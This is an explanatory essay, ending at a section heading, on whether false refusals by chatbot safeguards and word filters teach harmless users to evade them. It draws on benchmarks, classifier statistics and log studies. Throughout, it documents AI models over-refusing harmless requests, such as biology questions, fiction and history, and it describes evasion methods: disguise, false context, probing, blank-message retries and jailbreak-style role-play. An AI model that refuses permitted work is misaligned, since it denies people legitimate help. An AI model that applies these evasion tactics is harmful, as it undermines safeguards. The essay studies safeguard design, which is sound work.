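# How false positives teach ordinary users to evade filters

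## What a false refusal is, and how it could teach evasion

Chatbots, email providers and social media platforms run automated safeguards that block, weaken or redirect responses to prevent misuse. Because a safeguard relies on text and a few other signals rather than knowledge of what a person intends, it sometimes treats a harmless request as harmful. This error is a false positive. It is also a false refusal if the person who made the request gets a refusal, a block or a weaker answer as a result. False refusals waste people's time and try their patience. They may also teach people with nothing to hide to rephrase and disguise their requests and probe the safeguard. These skills could then spread, and users could stop believing that the safeguard has any right to constrain them.

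Almost immediately after Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a user filed a bug report saying that the model had refused to help edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Thomas Claburn of The Register mentions the report in *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), alongside a complaint from a user whose sessions triggered the safeguard even when the only input was a greeting. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for two later models, lists several options for users, which are editing the message and retrying, sending it to a less capable model, reporting the mistake and, for legitimate defensive security work, applying for a verification programme. The person with the résumé could also do things the page doesn't list, such as misrepresent what the document is, send version after version to find the phrase that caused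 the refusal, or close the window.

### Trained refusals, classifiers and fallbacks

Chatbots are trained to decline requests that resemble harmful ones, so they can also decline harmless requests, which is called a false refusal. *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses "how to kill a mosquito" as its stock example of a harmless request that looks harmful. The paper measured how likely a Llama 2 model was to begin its reply with a refusal. When one harmful prompt and one harmless look-alike were picked at random, the harmful one had the higher likelihood about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two groups overlapped enough that any cut-off would refuse some harmless prompts and answer some harmful ones.

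A classifier is a separate program that scores a request or response for risk and acts when the score passes a threshold. A harmless request that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful one that scores below it is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but blocks more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the developer has to build a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a case where the developer first accepted more false positives and then improved the classifier. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its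 tests.

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. It still depends on the classifier, so the classifier's errors remain, but a biologist whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none. A harmful request that the classifier misses still reaches the stronger model. The weaker model also has its own safeguards and may still block the flagged request.

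These mechanisms can look alike to the user. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a classifier block and the model's own refusal reach a software developer under the same status code, with an optional extra field to tell them apart. But the two respond differently to a second attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found identical prompts in chatbot logs that one model refused in one conversation and answered in another. So a person who rewords a request after the model's own refusal, and then gets an answer, may credit the rewording when the change was due to chance. Resending a request that a classifier blocked on Fable 5 doesn't work, according to Bricken and colleagues, because the flagged content is still in the conversation. A person facing a classifier may also edit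 the wrong text, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, and the trigger may be text that the user never typed.

Some safeguards weaken an answer without the user knowing. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5 for requests that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the immediate outcry. According to Fortune (2026), the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company conceded that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. The trade-off is awkward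 for anyone worried about teaching evasion, because hidden safeguards give users little to learn from but make them feel cheated when they find out.

### False positives since Scunthorpe

The problem is much older than chatbots. *Cyber-Liberties Update* (December 1995), a newsletter of the American Civil Liberties Union, passed on a Boston Globe report that the internet provider America Online (AOL) had banned the word "breast". Breast cancer patients protested online for several days, and the company agreed to reverse the policy. The account doesn't mention anyone disguising the word to get around the ban.

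The case that gave the problem its name came a few months later, when Doug Blackie tried to register with AOL from Scunthorpe, an industrial town in England, and the registration program rejected him. Vice's *Life on the internet is hard when your last name is Butts* explains that the filter scanned the registration fields for offensive strings of letters and found one in the town's name. According to RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on the dangers of computer systems, Blackie talked to AOL's staff in Dublin and then discovered that the program would accept the town with one letter changed. AOL adopted the misspelling, and its spokeswoman, quoted in Tedium (2016), said the company had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" while technicians worked on removing the block. Tedium differs from RISKS Digest in saying that customer support gave Blackie the altered name, but in both accounts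 a harmless customer learned a way around the filter.

Changing a letter gets the town's name past a string filter, but the same workaround would also help a customer who wanted to use the obscenity. Rob Kling, a computer scientist who commented in the same issue of RISKS Digest, was more concerned with AOL's authority to do this at all. He wrote that the willingness to excise identities in the name of decency "raises big issues of genuine decency". Both of today's concerns, that users learn a trick they can reuse and that they lose respect for the filter, were already present in 1996.

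Operators kept making the mistake and giving users workarounds. The usual fix is a list of exempt words, but The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word 'Scunthorpe' in them* describes an advertising filter that still lacked the exemption. In 2020, a word filter set up years earlier during a burst of spam blocked harmless posts to a mailing list on internet history. Olivier's *Update on filtered list posts* (2020) quotes a message in the thread asking members to change the spelling of the filtered word for the time being.

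Exempting words does little to prevent false refusals by today's chatbots, because a refusal can be triggered by something other than a word. An and colleagues generated many harmless prompts that contained no sensitive term but were still refused, because the model had misjudged the user's intent or applied a safety rule that did not fit. A user who could once guess that the town's name had triggered the filter now has much less information about the cause.

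### What people do after a block

Four responses need separate names. Clarification is rewording a request honestly so that its harmless purpose is plain, as when the person with the résumé explains that it is for a job application. Evasion is changing a request so that the safeguard misreads it, by disguise, false context or fragmentation. Probing is sending variations in order to learn what the safeguard reacts to, whether or not the person still wants the answer. Leaving covers giving up, switching to another service and doing the task by hand. A badly designed refusal can push people towards the extremes: *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026)

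 in emotionally and ethically sensitive exchanges, found that a refusal repeated word for word leads to a dead end in which the user either escalates or stops.

Clarifying a request doesn't weaken a safeguard, because it adds true information to base the next decision on. A person with a harmful purpose gains nothing by describing that purpose more plainly. Evasion works by causing the safeguard to misread the request, whether or not the user's purpose is innocent. A fair test of any rewording is therefore whether it would have helped someone who meant harm.

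Logs often lack the information needed to apply that test. A user who claims to be a nurse is clarifying if the claim is true and evading if it is false, but the log is identical in both cases. Similarly, An and colleagues argue that whether a request is harmful depends on intention, which can be impossible to discern from a short prompt. Kireyev's coding of messages sent after a refusal puts honest rewording and disguised requests in the same category, "rephrase or retry". Clarifying can also lead to evasion, since a person who finds that stating a profession helps may state it next time when it isn't true.

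An apparent workaround may be accidental. In May 2020, Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser, off the list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes the Guardian's report that misspellings of the name trended instead. Some users may have misspelled it on purpose, but typing errors are common, and removing the correct spelling leaves them at the top of the list.

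### The claim in five links

The claim that false refusals teach evasion is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. A safeguard blocks a harmless request. Human review of real traffic would support this if it showed that ordinary users meet such blocks often enough to notice. A very low rate would count against it, and so would a finding that most disputed blocks fall on debatable requests. The definition matters a good deal: An and colleagues labelled 1,191 of the 3,260 prompts in their test set "controversial" rather than harmless.

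2. The user tries again. The evidence to look for is more rewording after a refusal than after an answer to a comparable request. If people mostly leave, the chain stops here for most of them. Kireyev's logs contain plenty of both.

3. A successful retry teaches a method. If it does, people who have got through once should get through faster next time, using the same kind of change. If unaltered resends succeed just as often, or success does not improve with experience, they have learned nothing that works, whatever they believe.

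4. The user keeps the method, reuses it elsewhere and passes it on. Support would be the same technique turning up weeks later, on another service, or among people who learned it from someone a false refusal had hit. Skills that fade in days or die with the next update would count against it, as would evidence that hobbyists and security researchers invented most of the tricks in circulation.

5. Users stop accepting the safeguard, and misusers gain. These are two claims, and either could hold alone. Falling acceptance among people who have met false refusals, compared with similar people who have not, would support the first. The second needs misusers to succeed with methods that they would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic maintains that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which leaves less for them to pick up from frustrated biologists.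 Less skilled misusers might have more to gain.

Much depends on the fourth link. In an invented example, 1,000 harmless people are blocked, 500 try again, 100 of those use evasion, 40 get through and only 10, or 1 per cent of the original group, remember how. But if one of the ten posts the method where thousands read it, the number of people who know it no longer depends on how often the filter errs.

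False positives could also help people misuse models even if no one learns to evade filters. An and colleagues argue that complaints about false refusals push developers to relax their moderation, which makes malicious use easier, and that the backlash turns people against the values the safeguards exist to protect. They cite Google's withdrawal of a Gemini image feature after complaints, which shows that complaints can lead a company to change its product. They did not measure the effect on misuse or on public attitudes.

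### Rival explanations

A correlation between meeting refusals and evading filters would not prove that refusals teach evasion, because persistent people send more borderline requests, and so meet more refusals, and also give up less easily. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations that Kireyev studied, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue. When the comparison paired near-identical prompts from different users, the apparent effect shrank to 1.9 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Kireyev attributes the difference to people who treat a refusal as an obstacle to get past. To test whether refusals teach evasion, a study would need to compare similar people whose requests were refused or answered by chance, and then track what they do with later, unrelated requests.

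Many people give up after a refusal. For about half of the models Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. Someone who leaves gets no practice at evasion on that service, but they may take their request and their annoyance to a less guarded one.

Other users censor themselves. After one block, a person may avoid a whole subject, including questions the safeguard would have allowed. This is also a learned response, but the opposite of the evasion the claim predicts, and it is hard to detect because unsent questions leave no record. Refusals could therefore fall because the classifier has improved, because users have become better at evading it, or because they are asking less.

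Some people test limits for fun, and would do so even if a filter had no false positives. They are probably over-represented in the best public evidence, because Kireyev's conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which were collected on platforms with ties to research whose users skew towards enthusiasts and testers.

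## Counting how many harmless requests are blocked

False refusals can teach evasion widely only if many people encounter them. How common they seem depends on the measure. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful. A safeguard can have a tiny false positive rate and still be wrong almost every time it blocks something. Exposure is the chance that a user encounters at least one false block in a given period, such as a month.

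### Why most blocks can be wrong

In an invented example, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, with rounding, it does this:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All | 5,095 | 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 blocks are correct, or about 1.9%. The filter tells the two kinds of request apart reasonably well, since a harmful one is 190 times as likely to trigger it. But there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so blocking 0.5% of the harmless requests produces far more blocks than blocking 95% of the harmful ones.

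If b is the base rate, c the share of harmful requests caught and f the false positive rate, then

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

Catching more misuse barely raises precision, which would be only 2.0% even if the filter caught every harmful request. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% raises precision to 16%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

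The base rate matters just as much. If the same filter runs on a service where 1 request in 100 is harmful, about 66% of its blocks are correct. Precision depends on both the filter and its traffic, so a developer can't assume that a figure measured on a specialist security tool will hold for a general chatbot.

A filter with low precision can still be worth using. If the 95 harmful requests were steps towards a biological weapon, blocking them might justify annoying 5,000 people. But low precision means that nearly everyone with a reason to look for a way around the filter is innocent.

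### How often one person is blocked

Suppose that a user of the invented service sends 600 harmless requests a month, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked. The chance of a month without a false block is 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%. So about 95% of such users get at least one false block a month, and the average user gets three. If the rate were ten times lower, at 0.05%, about 26% of them would still get at least one a month.

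These averages mislead because real errors cluster by topic and by person. A second service could also have an average rate of 0.5% if 5% of its users were biologists and the filter wrongly blocked 10% of their requests and nobody else's. Only 5% of users would ever be wrongly blocked, but each of them would be blocked about 60 times a month, or twice a day. On the first service, where errors are spread evenly, most users would see an occasional block and might put it down to a glitch. The biologists would get a lot of practice at dealing with blocks, and they would have colleagues with the same problem to compare notes with. If false refusals do teach evasion, users probably learn it better when the errors are clustered.

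Anthropic's original estimate for its hidden safeguard on frontier AI development shows how much an average can differ from what individual organisations experience. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted at the time by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect about 3%, a hundred times the overall rate. The estimate included both correct and mistaken interventions.

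### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers usually study false refusals by running a model on a benchmark, a fixed list of harmless prompts that look harmful, and counting the refusals. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 such prompts, written by hand. It also includes harmful prompts in similar words, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, from the same year, used language models to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

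In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to build a harder list. One language model writes a prompt that seems dangerous but isn't, using people, places and objects from existing toxic prompts. A second model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe, and its feedback guides the next attempt. Other models then try to answer, and the procedure keeps the prompt only if at least one refuses. After a further automated check, human annotators picked about 1,100 prompts for the test set. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of these, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%.

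The prompts are on the list because some model refused them, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.5 refused half of the harmless requests it got from real users. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same set of models on five benchmarks, and the average refusal rate was 6% on OR-Bench, 12% on XSTest and 40% on FalseReject. Since the models didn't change, the difference comes from how people built the lists. Results also depend on scoring. DeepSeek-R1's score rises from 88% to 99.7% if a cautious partial answer counts as a success, though a user who needed the rest of the answer might not count it as one.

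A benchmark is more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, though a small one can miss real progress. On XSTest, two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Haiku and Sonnet, seemed to refuse harmless prompts about as often as the older Claude 2.1. An and colleagues found a large improvement on their own test set, which is about ten times the size of XSTest. The refusal rate on clearly harmless prompts fell from 70% for Claude 2.1 to 44% for Haiku and 34% for Sonnet. The decline was smaller on prompts they labelled controversial, a difference that a benchmark with only two labels would not show.

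Most of these lists consist of single prompts, but people often explain what they are doing over several messages. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course or a game set in a magical world, with 20 prompts in each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would look unsafe alone. Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model, refused about 70% of them on average, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models tested, answered a little over 60%. These figures may overstate the problem because, after the opening turn, the researchers gave each model only the new prompt and up to four of its own latest answers. They did not restate the scenario, so a model that had lost track of it might have been right to refuse.

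Benchmarks can also help find the cause of false refusals. The more recent *Refuse without Refusal* splits each reply used in safety training into a stock apology and a reason for refusing. Models trained on the apologies learned to react to surface cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to take a good photo. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

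Benchmark results don't show a developer how often a classifier blocks harmless requests in live use. A benchmark gives the same weight to a question that thousands of people ask every day as to one that nobody has ever asked. It also leaves out most of the material that a classifier may read along with the request.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The share of requests affected depends on session length, which the announcement does not give. If the triggers fell evenly, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests at ten requests per session, or about 0.1% at fifty. A person who opens 20 sessions a month, with a 5% chance of a fallback in each, has a 64% chance of at least one that month.

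The figure also includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false block. It averages over users with very different experiences, because Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back.

A second official figure is far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts through the programming interface and 0.49% in the Claude app. Both this and the session figure can be true, because the test prompts came from 16 areas of the company's usage policy, not from a sample of what people ask. The test also counted only prompts that the model "declined to engage with", so it probably didn't count a harmless question that fell back to the weaker model and got an answer there. The model refused about fifty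 times as often in the app as through the programming interface, which is a reason for caution about relying on either rate alone.

Outside evaluators encountered the classifiers by accident while measuring the model's abilities. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its index of ten tests. Evaluators then had to decide whether to count a blocked task as a failure or accept the weaker model's answer.

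One small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured false positives directly. It used 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of academic questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
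| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

The 36% is the least informative number in the test because it depends on the choice of subjects. More philosophy questions would have lowered it, and more biology questions would have raised it. It also includes virology, where blocks were expected under the test's own terms. Without virology, the total is 32 of 105, or 30%. The test used the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random selection, and ran them all through one tool with one fixed instruction at one point in time.

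Fifteen questions are also very few. Even if they had been chosen at random, 0 blocks out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, so the test doesn't show that security questions were safe from false blocks. The write-up emphasizes that introductory biology was blocked more often than virology, but a gap of four or more questions would arise about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The difference between biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's near-total block on biology at launch.

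The safeguards have changed since then, and not every change has reduced blocking. At the end of June, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier to stop a reported bypass, and it acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Fable 5.1 followed in September with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

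### Who meets the most false blocks

People who work or study near a dangerous subject are the clearest case. In biology, they included high-school students as well as researchers. In security, defenders use largely the same vocabulary as attackers. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block tasks such as debugging, log analysis, studying for certifications and taking malware apart to see how it works, but it expects some to be blocked anyway. Professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, are worse off, because Anthropic intends to block their work until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.

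People who write fiction or role-play also get false refusals, but how often depends heavily on the model. In the single-prompt part of Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen2-VL fully refused 49% of harmless role-play prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, fully refused 64% of requests for private details of fictional people, such as Harry Potter's social security number, even though refusing these requests protects nobody.

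There is less evidence on minority topics. Qwen2-VL fully refused 48% of the prompts about historical events, a category that includes the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia. Such refusals presumably affect people asking about the persecution of their own community the most. But these benchmarks don't record who is asking, so they can't show whether members of a minority are wrongly refused more often than other users.

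### Sampling and labelling blocked requests

A developer with access to the logs can get a better estimate than a benchmark gives, but first needs a correct list of blocks, which is hard to compile. Bricken and colleagues explain that once a Fable 5 conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, later turns can go straight to that model without a new marker in the reply. Counting markers therefore understates how many answers came from the weaker model, while counting those answers overstates how many times the classifier fired. Repeated attempts at the same request also distort the count. It makes sense to count the first block in each conversation separately from later ones, and to limit how many blocks from one account enter the sample.

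Reviewers can then read a random sample of the blocks and judge which were correct. This gives the precision. When harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate follows approximately:

false positive rate ≈ blocks × (1 − precision) / all requests.

A purely random sample would contain few blocks from small groups of users, so the developer should also take a minimum number from each topic, product and language, then weight the results by their real shares when calculating the total. The sample should not mix blocks from before and after a change to the classifier. Complaints help find faults but can't replace the sample, since they come only from people who noticed the block and thought it worth reporting.

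Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate. Of 1,000 random blocks from the invented filter above, about 19 would be correct. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of the harmless requests as harmful, about 20 more blocks would look correct, doubling the apparent precision. Having two people label each request independently helps reveal such errors. So does mixing in some allowed requests without telling reviewers which are which, because a request may look more suspicious to someone who knows it was blocked. Random review is a poor way to find misuse that the filter missed, because a reviewer in this example would have to read about 200,000 allowed requests to find one that was harmful.

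The labels need more than two values. An and colleagues call a prompt harmful only if it could not have an innocent purpose, harmless if the purpose is innocent in most cases, and controversial otherwise. Anthropic's scheme for cybersecurity has four levels: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means helpful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's scheme is more practical for reviewers because it sorts requests by task, so they don't have to guess the person's intentions.

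A developer and its users may still disagree about what counts as an error. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a company could reduce its false positives by widening what it intends to block, without unblocking any requests. A penetration tester with a signed contract who was blocked as intended would not be counted. Developers should therefore publish two rates, one for blocks that went against their own policy and one for all blocks of people who meant no harm. The second is harder to estimate because it depends on facts about the user that the logs may lack, but it is the one that matters for whether innocent people learn to evade filters.

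## Finding out what people do after a refusal

Counting false blocks doesn't show how many people try to get around them. Comparing what users do after a refusal with what they do after an answer isn't conclusive either, because the two groups asked for different things. People who ask a chatbot for something violent get more refusals than people who ask for a recipe, and they may be less likely to continue the conversation whatever reply they get.

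Refusing or answering the same requests at random would solve this, but it would mean answering some requests that the developer considers dangerous. Also, a company that builds its product on another developer's model usually can't control when the model refuses. Kireyev therefore looked for refusals that had already happened by chance.

### Refusals as a natural experiment

These chance refusals happen because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Ten conversations in Kireyev's data open with the same request, word for word, for a synopsis of an invented episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. A version of GPT-4 refused nine times and complied once. Chance therefore decided which conversations got a refusal, as a coin toss would in an experiment.

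*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides independent evidence that such reversals are common. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts five times each on four small open models, at the same randomness setting that WildChat used. Depending on the model, between 13% and 24% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (a refusal, a partial answer or a full one). Some of this variation was labelling noise, since 5% to 12% of prompts changed category even with the randomness turned off. Responses varied most where the harm was debatable. Llama 3.1 8B gave more than one kind of response to 89% of requests involving copyright, but to none of the 15 about self-harm. A natural experiment of this kind therefore reveals most about borderline requests and little about requests that a model always refuses.

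Kireyev applied the idea to 15 models in the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat logs. For each model, Kireyev tested whether a refusal in the first reply changed the chance that the user would send another message in the same conversation.

The simplest version of the method is matching. A program converts each opening request into about a thousand numbers that represent its meaning, and a moderation tool scores the request for risk. Kireyev pairs each refused request with an answered one that has similar numbers and a similar risk score, then compares how often users in the two groups wrote again.

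Matching throws away requests that have no near twin, so the main estimate uses weighting. One statistical model estimates e, the chance that the chatbot would refuse a particular request. Another estimates m, the chance that the user would write again if the chatbot answered. Y is 1 if the user did write again and 0 if not. The average of Y − m over the refused conversations is a first estimate of the effect of refusal. But m could be wrong, so the method also looks at how far off it was in conversations where the chatbot did answer, and corrects for the error:

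effect = [sum of (Y − m) over refused conversations − sum of (Y − m) × e/(1 − e) over answered conversations] / number of refused conversations.

Weighting the answered conversations by e/(1 − e) makes them resemble the refused ones. An answered request that had a 50% chance of refusal gets a weight of 1, and one that had a 10% chance gets about 0.11. In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.29 and the user did not write again, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the first sum.

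This adjustment can change the result a lot. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. The adjusted difference is only 3 points, because people who send risky requests tend to stop sooner whether or not they are refused.

The method still assumes that the numbers and the risk score reflect everything that affects both the refusal and the user's persistence. If the model reacts to signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to make it ignore its restrictions) that the numbers don't reflect, the estimate could be wrong. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 main comparisons, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result.

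### How many users stop

Kireyev analysed each model separately on each set of conversations, which gave 19 groups, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "general" means a sample of ordinary WildChat traffic, and "flagged" means a WildChat sample of only requests with a raised risk score. The analysis left out unflagged requests in every group.

| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal on users writing again, in percentage points | 95% interval |
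|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, flagged | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, flagged | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, flagged | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, flagged | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, flagged | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
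| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, flagged | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b without chat training, LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, flagged | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Only the first seven groups show a clear loss, of 3 to 17 points. The other six show no distinguishable effect. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini is narrow enough to rule out a loss of even one point, but the one for GPT-4o-mini on flagged requests is so wide that the true loss could be 11 points.

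GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the users and what they asked.

The results also depend on which replies count as refusals. Kireyev mainly used a language model to label the replies, then repeated the analysis with the classifier from *WildGuard* (2024), a set of open moderation tools. The losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4o remained, but the loss for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

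The strictest models are the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its flagged requests, which left too few answered ones for comparison. A separate classifier would be even harder to study, because it normally gives identical requests the same score, so its decisions on them don't vary by chance.

A bigger problem is that a user who stops writing in one conversation may not have given up. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo sample, 93% of conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations in roughly four in five matched pairs came from the same address, which suggests that the same person often sent nearly the same request twice. Someone who gets a refusal, opens a new chat and tries again is counted as having stopped, so part of the measured loss may be people retrying.

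People may also try again on another service. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had received a refusal, and interviewed six users in depth. One of the six switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals. Another came to accept the refusals, deciding that the chatbot had stopped the conversation for a reason. ChatGPT's logs might look the same in both cases.

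### What returning users wrote

Kireyev also had a language model classify the next message from every user who wrote again after a refusal in the 13 groups, 3,046 messages in all. For comparison, the model classified 2,000 messages that users sent after an answer. The percentages below exclude blank messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
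| Uses jailbreak-style tactics | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The top row can't show that refusals make people rephrase, because after an answer this category includes ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a shorter version, and is bound to be large. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined the same two collections and found that users often correct or rephrase after ordinary replies. The more telling difference is that jailbreak-style tactics, which include asking the model to play an unrestricted character, manipulating it and threatening it, were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

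These percentages cover only people who wrote again, which can exaggerate the difference. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 refused users return and 20% of them escalate, which makes 80 people. Of 1,000 users who got an answer, 500 return and 6.5% of them escalate, which makes about 33. Counting everyone, escalation is about 2.4 times as common after a refusal, rather than three times. If only 160 of the refused users had returned, 32 would have escalated, about the same number as among users who got an answer.

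Kireyev's counts imply that users wrote again in only about 14% of the 22,242 refused conversations. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 863 ended the conversation, 70 led to a retry or rephrasing, 23 to jailbreak-style tactics and 18 to a blank message. The remaining 26 or so led to something else, such as a complaint or a new topic.

For GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, the published figures imply that 14.1% of refused users wrote again and that 27.5% would have if the model had answered. If the overall percentages in the table applied to this model, about 27 in 1,000 refused users would escalate, compared with about 18 in 1,000 users who got an answer.

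Refusals may not have caused even this smaller difference. Kireyev matched requests when estimating how many users stopped, but not when comparing what they wrote. The answered messages are a general sample, while the refused requests were riskier on average and probably came from people more inclined to use such tactics. Several of the refused requests that Kireyev quotes already contain stock jailbreak text in the opening message, so the refusal can't have taught those users the technique.

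### The persistent retriers

The apparent increase of 8.2 points in the GPT-3.5-turbo group is statistically significant only when every conversation is treated as coming from a different person. But 76% came from addresses that appeared more than once. Allowing for this makes the margin of error more than six times as large, and the interval then includes zero. Kireyev's comparison between different users also suggested that some people were unusually persistent.

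After a refusal, 41% of the next messages in this group were blank, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. A blank message gives the model another chance to respond, and in a spot check the model often produced the content it had just refused. Among the messages with text, 61% retried or rephrased the request and 17% used jailbreak-style tactics. After an answer, only 5% used such tactics.

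Sending a blank message isn't evasion in the sense used here, because it doesn't disguise anything. These users may have learned that the refusals were unreliable, which could make them less willing to accept the next one, but they didn't need to learn how to mislead the model. Many of the people who reworded their requests might also have succeeded without rewording them.

### What the logs leave open

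The claim concerns harmless requests, but Kireyev did not separate them from harmful ones. The analysis covered every request that scored above 0.01 on a moderation scale. That threshold was low enough to include an exam question about the facial nerve and the *Encanto* request, which scored 0.18, along with requests for insults and threats. Some of the people who escalated had surely been wrongly refused, and others wanted something the model was right to withhold. We can't tell from the 19.5% figure how many there were of each.

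The users were also unusual. Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS as used mainly to evaluate models, with many edge cases and poorly defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to everyday use. They found that many of the LMSYS prompts that users followed with praise were jailbreak attempts, and that the praise served to encourage the model to go further. Such users are likely to treat a refusal as an expected obstacle, whereas a patient asking about a medication might not.

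Nobody followed the users over time either. Kireyev's outcome measure is a single message in a single conversation, so it can't show learning, which would mean that a person who got past one refusal used the same method on the next.

### Asking users directly

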